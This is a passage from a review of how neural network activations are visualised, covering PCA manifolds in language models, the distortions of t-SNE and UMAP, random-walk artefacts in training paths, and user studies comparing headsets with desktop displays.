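The final step of the calculation suits a 3D view best. Two components capture 92 per cent of the variance in the model's representation of the number of characters left in the line. Near the end of the model, this number and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a plane in a 3D plot separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91 per cent of the time. A person who rotated the plot could see how the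 model decides whether to break the line.

However, the researchers found the mechanism by starting with sparse features and an attribution graph, not by looking at a cloud. They noticed that several counting features were active at once and suspected a curve. They had first tried working without the graph and made little progress. They also warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is much harder when nobody knows which quantity to average over.

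In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in the open models Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The number of components varied a good deal from one quantity to another.

| What the model keeps track of | Components needed | Does a 3D view show most of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Characters left in the line (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 2 for 92% | Yes |
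| Characters so far (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 6 for 95% | In part |
| Depth of nested brackets | 1 for 90% | Yes |
| Column of a table | 1 for 90% | Yes |
| Indentation of computer code | 2 to 3 for 90% | Yes |
| Row of a table | 1 to 4 for 90%, depending on the model | Usually |
| Size of a number | 4 to 5 for 90% | In part, and in no clear order |

These percentages make the plots look more complete than they are. They measure variance among the averages, one for each value, but individual activations vary around those averages for many other reasons. A single outlier can also produce a high percentage. In Gemma-2-2B, the average for a bracket depth of zero points in a direction of its own, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. One component can hold most of the variance among these averages by separating zero from the rest, while showing little gradual change as depth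 increases.

Other manifolds are partly visible in three dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that three mid-sized language models place whole numbers on a generalised helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period above 2 needs its own circle, which takes two dimensions. A 3D view can show one circle and the straight direction in which the numbers increase, so a viewer looking at the period-10 circle, which groups numbers by their last digit, won't see the other cycles. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) finds a map of places in the United States in the language model Llama 2. Three of the map's features are much easier to predict from the activations than the rest, but the analysis also uses a larger set of 32, many of which pick out individual states after a rotation.

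Researchers also disagree about what these curves are. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) takes 366 activation vectors that trace a curve through the calendar in three PCA components, and gets a similar curve from 12 separate features that tend to be active at neighbouring dates. On this account, the model has a few ordinary features with overlapping ranges and no curved object. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats the curves as more than geometric artefacts, citing interventions in which moving an activation smoothly along a curve also changes the model's output smoothly, for instance when it names a colour from its code. This shows that the curve matters to behaviour, though a chain of overlapping features might respond the same way. A 3D plot looks the same under both accounts, so it can't settle the question.

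### What t-SNE and UMAP do to sizes and gaps

PCA often hides clusters, because it may leave out the directions that separate them. t-SNE and UMAP usually show clusters much more clearly, but the sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are hard to trust.

t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. For each point i, it gives every other point j a weight of

exp(−dᵢⱼ² ÷ 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. It then shifts the points around in the drawing until probabilities calculated from the drawing, with a slightly different formula, match the original ones as well as possible.

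The software picks the scale σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Points in a sparse cluster get a larger σ than points in a dense one, so the two clusters tend to come out at similar sizes. If a network represents all 1s almost identically but spreads its 8s widely, a t-SNE plot may not show this difference.

The gaps between clusters are even less reliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's probabilities unchanged. Each weight and the total it is divided by are multiplied by the same factor, exp(−C ÷ 2σᵢ²), which cancels. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart, giving squared distances of 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the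 distances 10.05 and 10.44, which differ by only 4 per cent, but t-SNE can still draw the same two well-separated clusters.

Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They also built such a dataset from real measurements of single cells. Its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from that of the original data, although the clusters in the new dataset were far less separate.

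They also prove that when all the points are nearly equidistant, tiny changes in the distances can produce any drawing t-SNE is capable of making. In their experiments, UMAP was also extremely unstable on such data. The class averages of a collapsed network are nearly equidistant, so the arrangement of its ten clusters on a t-SNE plot may well depend on differences too small to matter. In the t-SNE drawings described earlier, two clusters of handbags seemed to merge from layer to layer. The activations may have come together, or a small change in distances may have produced a large change in the drawing.

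A t-SNE plot can also hide outliers. However extreme a point is, t-SNE can't place it much farther from the other points than about three times their width, and it usually places it far closer. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of which were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Someone searching for a rare input that a network handles strangely therefore can't rely on t-SNE to make it stand out.

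Analysts often read the gaps in these plots as real distances. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found this to be common in published research. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers and also found that people frequently use the plots to study relationships between clusters. *DRtool* (2025) adds that t-SNE and UMAP often show clusters where the data has none. A headset can make matters worse if it helps people judge the gap between two clusters more accurately, because they'll have more confidence in a distance that means very little.

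The plots are still useful for some things. Earlier proofs show that t-SNE will display well-separated round clusters if the data contains them. *Ptolemy* (2026), which lays out data analyses on a UMAP map, ranks closeness between near neighbours as the most trustworthy thing to read from such a map. Large distances support the conclusion that points are unrelated, but not that one pair is twice as unrelated as another, and absolute position means nothing. Jeon and colleagues suggest alternatives such as densMAP and UMATO, which preserve distances and densities better.

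No method can remove the problem completely. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) require only that a drawing place neighbours closer together than other points. For the overwhelming majority of possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are not enough when there are many points. However, most possible patterns are random, and real data may be much more orderly. Chains and loops, which resemble the counting curve and the circle of 97 numbers, are among the patterns that need few dimensions.

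### Smooth curves from random steps

People also use PCA to draw how a network changes during training. Each point is the complete set of weights at one moment, and together the points form a path. These paths often look smooth and simple, and most of the variance lies in the first two or three components, but this doesn't establish that training follows a simple route through the full weight space.

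Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that a path with no route at all looks much the same. In a random walk, each position is the previous position plus a random step. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, PCA puts a share of about

6 ÷ (π²k²)

of the variance on the k-th component. That gives 61 per cent for the first, 15 for the second and 7 for the third, or 83 per cent in a 3D plot. The walk could have 10,000 dimensions or ten million.

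The path also looks smooth. Random steps in a huge space are almost perpendicular to one another, so the walk never doubles back, and the squared distance between two positions depends only on how many steps separate them. PCA therefore finds slow waves in time. After t of n steps, the position on component k is proportional to

(1/k) × cos(πkt/n).

If the first coordinate is x, the second is ½cos(2πt/n). By a standard identity this equals x² − ½, so the first two components trace a parabola. Pairs of higher components trace more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves closely matched the formula.

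They then recorded the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The path of its weights closely resembled a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance than the formula predicts. This excess suggests that training drifted in a consistent direction for long stretches. The smooth curve isn't evidence of such drift, because random steps produce it too.

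A null model is data generated without the structure of interest, to show what a pattern looks like when it arises by chance. For a training path, an analyst could generate a few hundred random walks with the same number and sizes of steps, apply PCA to each, and examine only how the real path differs from them. Without this comparison, a viewer who flies along a training path in a headset will probably be impressed by a cosine curve that a random walk would also produce.

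By the same formula, the first six components of a long random walk hold about 91 per cent of the variance, close to the 95 per cent for the 150 counts on the counting curve. Gurnee and colleagues themselves show that rippling curves appear whenever many points have to fit into a few dimensions while each stays close to its neighbours on the curve. The helix is therefore weak evidence by itself, and their case rests mainly on the interventions.

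### Can people see past three dimensions?

One way around the limit is to keep changing the axes, as in the grand tour, which Daniel Asimov invented in 1983. *Evaluating the Influence of Stereoscopy on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots* (van Onzenoodt, Kreiser and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a sequence of flat scatterplots of the same high-dimensional data. The axes rotate slowly through the full space, so the points drift across the screen, and two classes that overlap in one view can separate in another.

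Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, applied this to image classifiers, including one for handwritten digits. They prefer it to t-SNE and UMAP for following a network through training, because a linear projection turns a small change in the data into a small change in the picture, so a sudden jump in a cluster reflects a sudden change in the network. Users can also drag an axis or a group of points to steer the tour towards the view they want.

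Many of their examples plot the network's ten output probabilities, and the tour works well at that size. If ten classes form a simplex, a random flat view shows on average two ninths of the squared distance between any two of them, so no pair stays hidden for long. With 768 dimensions, the average falls to 0.26 per cent, and a viewer could watch for hours without seeing a particular direction clearly. An analyst can shorten the search by first reducing the data to ten or twenty dimensions, or by using software to find interesting views. The viewer also has to compare the current view with remembered ones, which Munzner advises designers to avoid.

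A more ambitious idea is to train people to think in four dimensions. In *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans* (2008), Aflalo and Graziano had people practise moving through a computer-generated maze with four spatial dimensions. After following a winding corridor to its end, participants had to point straight back to the hidden starting place. They learned to do this accurately, which suggests they combined movements in all four dimensions into one sense of direction.

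In *Human Four-Dimensional Spatial Intuition in Virtual Reality* (2009), Ambinder, Wang and colleagues found that people with a basic knowledge of geometry had some ability to judge the lengths of lines in four-dimensional space and the angles between them, even though they had little exposure to the task and received no feedback on their answers.

These results are surprising, but corridors and single lines are much simpler than a cloud of 10,000 points. Even a fourth dimension would leave out most of the variance. It would raise the share shown from 33 to 44 per cent for ten equidistant classes, and from 0.39 to 0.52 per cent for 768 dimensions of equal variance.

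## Whether walking, reaching and turning improve understanding

Someone who walks around a 3D plot sees near points slide across far ones and also feels their own movement through their muscles and inner ear. Someone who turns the plot with a mouse gets only the visual motion. That may be enough for tracing lines, since Ware and Franck found that motion reduced errors even when the network turned by itself.

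Bodily motion could still help in other ways. Leaning is so easy that people may look at the data from more angles than they would with a mouse. They may remember where the 4s are after walking over to them. People also already know how to turn their heads, whereas a mouse user has to work the controls while thinking about the data. Few experiments isolate any of these effects, because changing the display usually changes the picture too.

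### Walking in front of a wall

Wall-sized screens are good for testing whether walking helps, because the picture is flat and so stereopsis and 3D layouts can't affect the results. Ball, North and Bowman (2007), in *Move to improve*, found that people using larger displays moved their bodies more, zoomed and panned less, and performed better.

That is a correlation, and a larger screen also shows more at once. *Effects of Large, High-Resolution Displays for Geospatial Information Visualization* (Ball, 2006) describes an experiment in which 32 people studied a map of Houston with more than 3,500 houses for sale, on a screen between one and eight monitors wide. On the widest screen, participants could read more prices without zooming, which would have saved them time even if they had stood still. Ball and North (2008), in *The effects of peripheral vision and physical navigation on large scale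 visualization*, therefore separately varied the field of view and the opportunity to move. The opportunity to move mattered more on most tasks.

Physical movement can also mean turning in place. In another of Ball's experiments, people searched maps and followed routes on a bank of monitors that was either flat or curved around them. On the easier tasks they took an average of 111 seconds with the curved bank and 146 with the flat one, but Ball found no significant difference when the hard tasks, on which many people ran out of time, were included. Five of the eight people at the widest flat display stood up at least once, while people at the curved one mostly turned their heads or bodies. The result on the easier tasks fits an older finding from psychology that people point to objects in a room more accurately after physically turning than after imagining the turn. Physically moving to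 a new spot has shown no such advantage over imagining the move.

In *Is moving improving?*, Jakobsen and Hornbæk (2015) varied whether people could walk while sorting items on a three-metre wall display. Everyone could zoom and pan. Being free to walk did not improve performance, and most people who could walk did so little or not at all. In a second experiment, people could use only their bodies or only zooming and panning, and those who used their bodies did better. So walking can be the better way to get around a large display, but people who can zoom tend to do that and stay where they are. Headset software usually offers zoom controls too.

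The task also matters. In *Effects of Display Size and Navigation Type on a Classification Task*, Liu, Chapuis and colleagues compared a wall 5.5 metres wide with a 30-inch monitor. Both displays showed 160 lettered discs in 32 boxes. Twenty-four discs were in the wrong box, and the 12 participants had to move them until all the discs in each box had the same letter. The easy version used two letters and the hard version used four.

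| Size of the letters | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Large, readable without zooming | Monitor 30.5% faster | Monitor 17.1% faster |
| Medium | No significant difference | Wall 22.7% faster |
| Small | Wall 16.0% faster | Wall 34.9% faster |

With large letters, people at the wall walked nearly five metres per trial and were slower than people sitting at the monitor. They held a trackpad while the desktop users had a mouse, which may explain some of the difference. With small letters, people at the wall were faster, but Liu and colleagues doubt that the distance people moved explains it, because desktop users moved the view across their screen about as far as the others walked, or less. More likely, people at the wall were faster because they could glance at a distant box, or drop a disc into it, without walking to it. Sorting several hundred feature descriptions from a language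 model into groups is much the same task, so a wall might well help there too.

*Physically Large Displays Improve Performance on Spatial Tasks* reports that people are better at mentally rotating shapes on a large display than on a small one, when both fill the same part of the viewer's vision. Nobody had to walk to get that benefit, so a study comparing a wall display with a monitor can attribute to walking an improvement that came from the size of the screen.

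### Remembering places and touching models

A memory palace is an ancient way to memorise a list. You imagine a building, leave one item in each spot, and later retrace your steps in your mind. For *Virtual memory palaces*, Krokos, Plaisant and Varshney (2019) built these palaces on a computer and filled them with portraits of well-known people. Forty participants studied the portraits both in a headset, turning their heads to look around, and on a monitor, using a mouse. Their recall was 8.8 per cent higher with the headset.

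This is some of the best evidence for place memory, though the headset changed what people saw as well as how they moved. It also conflicts with Kotlarek's network study, in which people remembered the positions of nodes better on a desktop. The results may differ because each portrait in a palace hangs somewhere distinctive, whereas a node in a network looks much like the nodes around it. A point in an activation cloud has even less to set it apart. The flat drawing may also have helped Kotlarek's participants by giving them a better overview, as several of them said it did. Jansen, Schjerlund and Hornbæk note in *Effects of Locomotion and Visual Overview on Spatial Memory* that an overview may itself help people form a spatial memory.

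*Evaluating the Efficiency of Physical Visualizations* (Jansen, Dragicevic and Fekete, 2013) compared solid 3D bar charts with 3D bar charts on a screen. People retrieved information more efficiently from the solid ones. Showing the on-screen chart in stereo helped little, as did letting people rotate it by turning a prop in their hands. The paper attributes the solid charts' advantage to touch and to the perfect realism of a physical object. For example, a finger resting on one bar can mark the place while the eyes move to another. Current headsets let people grasp a cloud of points but not feel it, so they offer manipulation without touch, which helped little in this experiment.

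### What analysts do with the space

In *There Is No Spoon*, Batch, Cunningham and colleagues took a headset to a US federal agency, where 12 professional analysts, nearly all economists, used it to explore real economic data. In the software, ImAxes, each variable is a stick the user can pick up. Holding two sticks at right angles makes a scatterplot, and adding a third makes it 3D.

Most of the analysts stayed in one place and arranged the charts around themselves, within reach. None used the full circle of space while exploring. They put new charts in the nearest gap, kept one or two at a time and threw the rest away. They arranged the charts more neatly when they had to present their findings, and several laid them out from left to right in the order of the story. The six whose movements the researchers analysed moved 8.1 metres a minute while presenting, compared with 5.4 while exploring.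 The room was only three metres square, which probably limited how much they walked.

Seven of the 12 analysts felt more engaged than in their usual working environment, and many liked how quickly they could make a chart. But the study had no desktop group and didn't score whether the analysts' conclusions were right. The analysts also explored for only about four and a half minutes on average, so the study can't show how people would work once the novelty had worn off. Several analysts said the headset didn't suit their jobs, which involve programming and constant switching between tools, and interpretability researchers would probably say the same.

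*Evaluating Navigation and Comparison Performance of Computational Notebooks* (Krokos and colleagues, 2024) quantifies that objection. A computational notebook is a document that mixes blocks of code with their results, and is widely used for data analysis. The researchers split notebooks into about ten windows. In the headset, the windows hung in a semicircle and people walked or turned to see them, while on the desktop people scrolled. All 20 participants used both.

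| What people did | Headset | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faulty block of code and delete it | 18.8 s | 34.7 s |
| Find a misplaced block and move it to the right spot | 21.7 s | 47.8 s |
| Typing during a later task, in an ordinary notebook | 144.3 s | 7.2 s |

The headset roughly halved the time people took to find things. It brought no overall gain in the later task, in which people changed settings in the code and compared the results. That task needed only small edits, but typing took 20 times as long on a virtual keyboard as on a real one. With typing time removed, the headset was faster for ordinary notebooks, but not significantly faster when people used a feature that let them run several versions side by side. That feature saved a good deal of time on both displays.

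The navigation result doesn't isolate the effect of bodily movement. The headset showed all ten windows at once and the monitor only two or three, so desktop users had to remember what was off screen. A second monitor or a clickable outline might have reduced the headset's advantage. Everyone completed every task, so the study measures speed and doesn't show whether people understood the code better.

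### When people move instead of the data

*Desktop versus VR for collaborative sensemaking* (Yang, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight groups of four solved crime puzzles. Each group solved one puzzle in headsets and another at desktops. Each person had six clues that nobody else could see. The group dragged words from the clues into a shared space and linked them into a mind map showing who was where and when.

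The groups answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly in headsets and 79 per cent at desktops. They took about 34 minutes in headsets and 31 at desktops. Every group completely solved the easier puzzle in both settings, so these scores might not show a modest difference. The mind maps made in headsets contained 91 per cent of the links they should have, compared with 97 per cent for those made at desktops. More of the nodes in the headset maps were duplicates (29 per cent against 23), and participants found these maps harder to read.

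Yang and colleagues attribute this to how people dealt with overlapping notes. On a desktop, people had to tidy them up, so they merged their maps and put related clues together. In a headset, they could see past an overlap by taking a step, and moving notes felt like hard work, so they walked around the tangle and often made a new copy of a note rather than fetch the old one. Headset users talked more about the crime and less about the diagram.

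This complicates the argument from Tetris. Kirsh and Maglio's players made thinking easier by moving the shapes, and the nearest equivalent here is rearranging the notes. Walking around a diagram gives the viewer a new angle but doesn't make the diagram any better organised. Only one group answered every question of the harder puzzle. It used headsets, and it was also the only group to sort its notes onto several flat panels. One group is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can still organise what they find while wearing a headset.

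Participants rated the headset more engaging (6.0 out of 7, against 5.3), and 59 per cent preferred it. The researchers improved the software after every two groups, so the comparison covers four slightly different versions.

### Replaying a colleague's analysis

*Evaluating Replay Techniques for Asynchronous Task Handover in Immersive Analytics* provides the strongest evidence that free movement can improve understanding. Gou, Long and colleagues (2026) recorded an analyst working in ImAxes and replayed the session to people who would have to take over the work. The viewers then answered questions about the findings and the analyst's intentions, and drew a flowchart of the steps. These tests measure understanding more directly than counting clusters does.

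In the first phase, 12 people watched replays on a PC and another 12 watched them in a headset. Everyone saw replays in three ways: through the analyst's eyes, from a camera that followed the analyst on a fixed path, and while free to move around the scene. Headset users did significantly better on both tests when they could walk around. PC users, who steered with a keyboard and mouse, did no better with that freedom, and most of them liked it least. One complained that steering "consumes attention and makes you skip important information".

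When the camera followed a fixed path, understanding did not differ significantly between the PC and headset groups, although headset users could still turn their heads and look around. When people could go where they liked, the headset group understood more. If stereopsis or a surrounding view were responsible, the headset should have helped in all three versions. This suggests that the benefit came from walking, or at least from how easy walking is compared with steering by keyboard. But each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a real benefit in the fixed-path versions.

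For the second phase, Gou and colleagues improved both systems, added pause and rewind buttons, and had 12 new people use each.

| Measure | Headset | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, seven questions | 5.58 | 3.96 |
| Reconstructing the steps | 3.58 | 2.67 |
| Recalling where a chart was | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The headset was significantly better on the first two measures, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Walking around did not significantly improve their recall of where the charts were.

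This second comparison is less informative than it appears. Because PC users had disliked steering, the researchers removed it and let them switch between the analyst's view and the following camera. PC users could therefore see only what those two cameras showed, while headset users could inspect a 3D chart from any side. The original analyst had also worked in a headset and arranged the charts in a room, which favours viewers who can enter that room. A PC version that let people click on a chart and turn it would have been a tougher test of the headset's advantage.

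### More presence, less learning

Headsets reliably make people feel that they are somewhere else, but they can also reduce learning. *Adding immersive virtual reality to a science lab simulation causes more presence but less learning* (Makransky, Terkildsen and Mayer, 2019) reports both effects in 52 university students, who used a simulated science laboratory in a headset or on a PC.

Students felt a much stronger sense of presence in the headset than on a PC, by 1.30 standard deviations, but they learned less, by 0.80 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average headset learner at about the 21st percentile of the PC learners. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the headset also placed a heavier mental load on students. The researchers think the immersive lab distracted students and left them less capacity for the science.

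Wu, Yu and Gu (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Effectiveness of immersive virtual reality using head-mounted displays on learning performance*, a meta-analysis of 35 studies. On average, headset learners did better than the comparison group by 0.24 standard deviations, which would put the average headset learner at about that group's 59th percentile.

Both results can be right, because an average of 0.24 can easily include individual studies in which the headset did harm. Makransky and colleagues also gave both groups the same simulation on different displays, while many of the studies in the meta-analysis compared a headset with some other kind of teaching. The benefit was larger when the alternative was a lecture or real-world practice. A headset lesson may beat a lecture because it contains an interactive simulation, and the same simulation on a laptop might have done as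 well or better.

For teaching how the digit network works, the laptop version is therefore the standard that an immersive version would have to outperform. Neither result isolates the effect of bodily movement, since both compare whole displays or whole lessons. A broader review, *Human task performance and associated internal states in extended reality* (2025), covers 79 studies and finds the evidence on performance inconclusive, with little agreement on which headset features help or hinder it.

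### The same viewpoints without the walk

Moving almost always shows people something new, which is the main reason it is hard to tell whether the movement itself improves understanding. VirtualDesk users turned their cloud far more than people at the monitor did, so they may have been accurate because they used their hands or because they saw the cloud from more sides. If the extra viewpoints are what helps, a desktop program that slowly turns the cloud by itself, or has a button for each useful angle, would be a cheaper way to provide them.

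An experiment on the digit cloud could tell these apart with three groups, all using the same headset. One group walks around the cloud. Another stays seated and turns it with a controller. Each person in the third group sits and watches a recording of what one of the walkers saw. Everyone then says which digits the network is likely to confuse, and the experimenter checks their answers against the network's mistakes.

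If the walkers did no better than the people who watched their recordings, the viewpoints alone would explain their success. If they beat the recordings but only matched the controller group, the benefit would come from choosing where to look, which a mouse also allows. There would be a case for walking itself only if the walkers beat both groups, but the experimenter would still need to check how many angles the controller group tried, because people who find a control awkward tend to stop using it. Some of Gou's PC users steered to one good spot and stayed there for most of the replay.

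## Headset studies with real neural networks

The three-group experiment on the digit cloud is hypothetical, but two teams have run simpler comparisons with real neural networks. One team showed people the activations of trained classifiers and asked them to judge how accurate each classifier was. The other gave students a lesson on how a network recognises digits. Both teams compared a headset with an ordinary screen and scored people's answers. Theirs seem to be the only published headset studies of neural networks that did both.

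### Judging a classifier from its last hidden layer

For *Visual Cue Effects on a Classification Accuracy Estimation Task in Immersive Scatterplots* (2022), Fumeng Yang (not the Yang of the crime-puzzle study), Tompkin and colleagues recruited 32 people who had taken a graduate-level course in machine learning or a related subject, or who used machine learning in their research. On each trial, participants looked at a scatterplot of coloured dots for up to a minute, then estimated what percentage of the test items a neural network had classified correctly.

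Each dot represented one test item, such as a photograph. Its colour showed the item's true class, and its position came from the activations in the network's last hidden layer, which t-SNE had reduced to two or three coordinates. The output units compute their scores from that layer alone, so a network can classify well only if the layer keeps the classes apart. The plot usually shows clumps of a single colour for a good network and mixed colours for a poor one.

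The researchers needed networks of varying quality, so they saved a copy of each after every pass through the training data. One network sorted small photographs into ten classes and produced plots of 5,000 dots. The other answered simple questions about short texts, and its plots had six classes and 1,000 dots. Yang and colleagues avoided the digit images partly because many students already know them, and partly because networks trained on such easy images are nearly always accurate, which would have left little to estimate.

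They then varied features of the display separately and in combination, much as Bowman and colleagues recommend. People used either a 24-inch monitor or an HTC Vive Pro headset. The plot was either still or movable. Desktop users moved it with a mouse and keyboard, while headset users could walk around it and turn it with a controller. Some plots were flat and others 3D, and the 3D ones varied in shading and in whether distant dots looked smaller. Each participant did 104 scored trials, and the analysis covers 3,320 in all.

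The statistical model treats each ingredient as a multiplier:

expected error = a baseline × the factor for the device × the factor for movement × …

A factor below 1 means smaller errors. The range in brackets has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true factor, given the data and the model.

| Change in the display or data | Effect on error | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor to headset | × 0.99 (0.86 to 1.13) | × 1.45 (1.28 to 1.65) |
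| Still view to movable view | × 0.87 (0.81 to 0.94) | × 1.80 (1.63 to 2.02) |
| Flat plot to 3D plot | × 1.11 (0.96 to 1.28) | × 1.12 (1.03 to 1.24) |
| Simpler to more realistic shading | × 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04) | × 1.01 (0.96 to 1.06) |
| Constant dot size to perspective | × 1.00 (0.94 to 1.05) | × 1.04 (1.00 to 1.08) |
| Text network to image network | × 1.06 (0.87 to 1.30) | × 1.15 (1.00 to 1.32) |

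Movement was the only change that clearly reduced errors. It multiplied them by 0.87, so people who were off by 10 percentage points with a still view would be off by 8.7 points with a movable one. The gain was modest, and people spent 80 per cent longer on each plot.

The best estimate is that the headset would turn the same 10 points into 9.9, but the range is wide, from a benefit about as large as the one from movement to a similar amount of harm. It is much clearer that the headset slowed people down. Part of the delay came from a fault that occasionally made the headset's screen flash, mostly when people were moving around, and some participants had little experience with headsets.

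The third dimension probably did slightly more harm than good to accuracy. The model gives a 91 per cent probability that it increased errors, although the increase could be tiny. The flat plots were always still, so the factor of 1.11 compares them with 3D plots that people couldn't turn. To compare a still flat plot on a monitor with a movable 3D plot in a headset, we can multiply the three factors:

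error: 0.99 × 0.87 × 1.11 ≈ 0.96

time: 1.45 × 1.80 × 1.12 ≈ 2.9

People using the full immersive version would therefore make almost the same errors as people using an ordinary flat scatterplot, but take nearly three times as long. This calculation is rough because it ignores some interactions between the ingredients, but the difference in time is too large for them to matter much.

### Walking against the mouse

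Yang and colleagues found no clear sign that being able to move reduced errors more in the headset than on the monitor, as it should have if walking helps more than using a mouse. Being able to move roughly doubled response times in the headset and increased them by about half on the monitor. When participants described how they had explored the plots, nine mentioned turning them or looking from different angles, and three mentioned walking or moving.

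Twelve participants called the headset distracting or uncomfortable, and twelve called it helpful or entertaining. About two thirds of the participants said they had judged accuracy by how much the colours mixed or overlapped, and about half by how well the classes separated. Both strategies work on a flat plot. This fits the earlier results on point clouds, where depth seemed most useful to people looking for clusters that weren't already coloured.

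Munzner's worry about perspective gets only limited support. In principle, making distant dots smaller could stop people from seeing that dots of the same colour belong together, but on average perspective made no difference to errors. It may have done some harm when people explored the image network in a headset with a movable view. The estimated range for the average error was 5.9–9.6 points without perspective and 6.8–10.9 with it, but these ranges overlap a good deal.

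This comparison of devices was less controlled than the one in O'Keeffe's forest experiment, which matched the sharpness of the two displays. Here the plot filled about 34 degrees of the viewer's vision in the headset and 13 on the monitor, but the headset showed only half as many pixels per degree. A sharper headset might do better. But anyone buying equipment in 2022 would have faced much the same trade-off between size and sharpness, so the result is fair as a comparison of real devices.

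t-SNE may also have hidden differences between the displays. It tends to draw clear clumps whichever display shows them, and the researchers suggest that this may have outweighed the visual cues they varied. They tried the alternatives first. PCA left the classes impossible to distinguish, and UMAP packed the dots of each class too tightly.

The largest limitation is that nobody would use a scatterplot to estimate a network's accuracy in practice. To colour the dots, the researchers needed the true class of every test item, and with those labels a program can calculate the accuracy exactly. Participants' estimates were typically off by between 5 and 13 points, depending on the display. Yang and colleagues call it a manufactured task. They chose it because it has a right answer and involves the same kind of looking as real diagnostic work, such as finding two classes that a network confuses.

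It is therefore good evidence about reading a plot of real activations, a task closer to interpretability than counting artificial clusters. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because a participant could estimate a network's accuracy without knowing which items the network got wrong.

### A lesson on digits at Purdue

Teaching is a more natural use for a headset, since beginners need a general picture of how a network works and can learn it from a small example. A team at Purdue University built ACHIEVE, a headset lesson on how a network recognises handwritten digits. Magana, Feijoo-Garcia and colleagues (2025) compare it with a laptop version in *Evaluating eXtended Reality (XR) and Desktop Modalities for AI Education*. Two other papers analyse the same participants, so the three count as one experiment.

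The 29 headset users sat at a real desk, which they could see through the headset's cameras. The network's layers appeared around them as panels in an arc of about 240 degrees. They could use a handheld controller like a laser pointer to select a unit and read its activation, or to draw a digit and watch the network process it. The other 27 participants had the same lesson on a laptop, with flat graphics and a mouse. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions during the lesson.

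| Average | Headset | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz score, out of 6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Length of session | 12.1 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Willingness to recommend, out of 10 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Distance the pointer moved | 132.5 m | 9.5 m |
| Clicks | 118 | 92 |

Headset users in the Purdue study liked their lesson more and spent 25 per cent longer on it, but they scored no better. This resembles the result of Makransky's science lab study, where the headset increased users' sense of presence but reduced their learning. The Purdue data shows no clear loss of learning.

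Magana and colleagues suggest that the equipment distracted people from the content, which is plausible, since just over half of the headset group had never used extended reality before. The headset scores were also more spread out. Everyone in the laptop group got at least three answers right, while three headset users got only one or two. The equipment may have seriously hindered a few people and not affected the others. But these three also knew the least about the subject beforehand, on average, so they might have struggled with a laptop too.

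### Which questions the students got wrong

The average of 4.2 doesn't show how much the results differed between questions. Feijoo-Garcia, Zhang and colleagues give the headset group's answers one by one in *Students' Conceptual Explanations of Neural Networks Enabled by Extended Reality Learning* (2025). In the questions, ReLU is the rule that replaces hidden units' negative totals with zero, and softmax is the final formula that produces the probabilities.

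| Question | Correct answers, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| What do the weights represent? | 27 |
| What does ReLU do with a negative input? | 27 |
| What is the main purpose of softmax? | 27 |
| What is ReLU used to introduce? | 24 |
| How many input units does this network have? | 12 |
| Which of four test digits does the network classify with the least confidence? | 5 |

Students did well on the first four questions, which they could have answered from a textbook, but badly on the two about the network displayed around them. They gave five correct answers to the last question, which had four options (0, 1, 3 and 8), while guessing would have produced about seven.

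Only the last of the six questions tests whether students knew how this particular network behaves. It should also have suited the headset, because students could feed in each digit and read off the result. Headset users may have found it hard because the four probabilities were almost the same, or because they had to look at the digits one at a time and remember each result. A small table of the four numbers would have spared them from remembering. The breakdown covers only headset users, so the laptop group may have found the question just as hard.

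The students also did two small experiments. In one, they wrote a 3 near the edge of the drawing pad and explained how its position could affect the prediction. In the other, they wrote a digit that the network couldn't recognise, and described when recognition is likely to fail. Some of their explanations were good. One student reasoned that the weights suit digits in the centre because the digits in the training images were centred. Another drew a 2 with a slanted base and predicted that the network might classify it as a 3.

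This is close to the prediction test of Barez and colleagues. But the researchers sorted the explanations by theme and didn't score the predictions, so we can't tell how often the students were right. The exercise also doesn't require a headset, since a laptop user can draw a 3 in the corner of a box just as easily.

### 132 metres of pointing

In the third paper, *Spatial Exploration Behavior in XR Learning* (2026), Gu, Zhang and colleagues report that headset users moved their pointers 14 times as far as laptop users did. Their heads travelled an average of 22.5 metres and turned through a total of 9,818 degrees, or about 27 full rotations.

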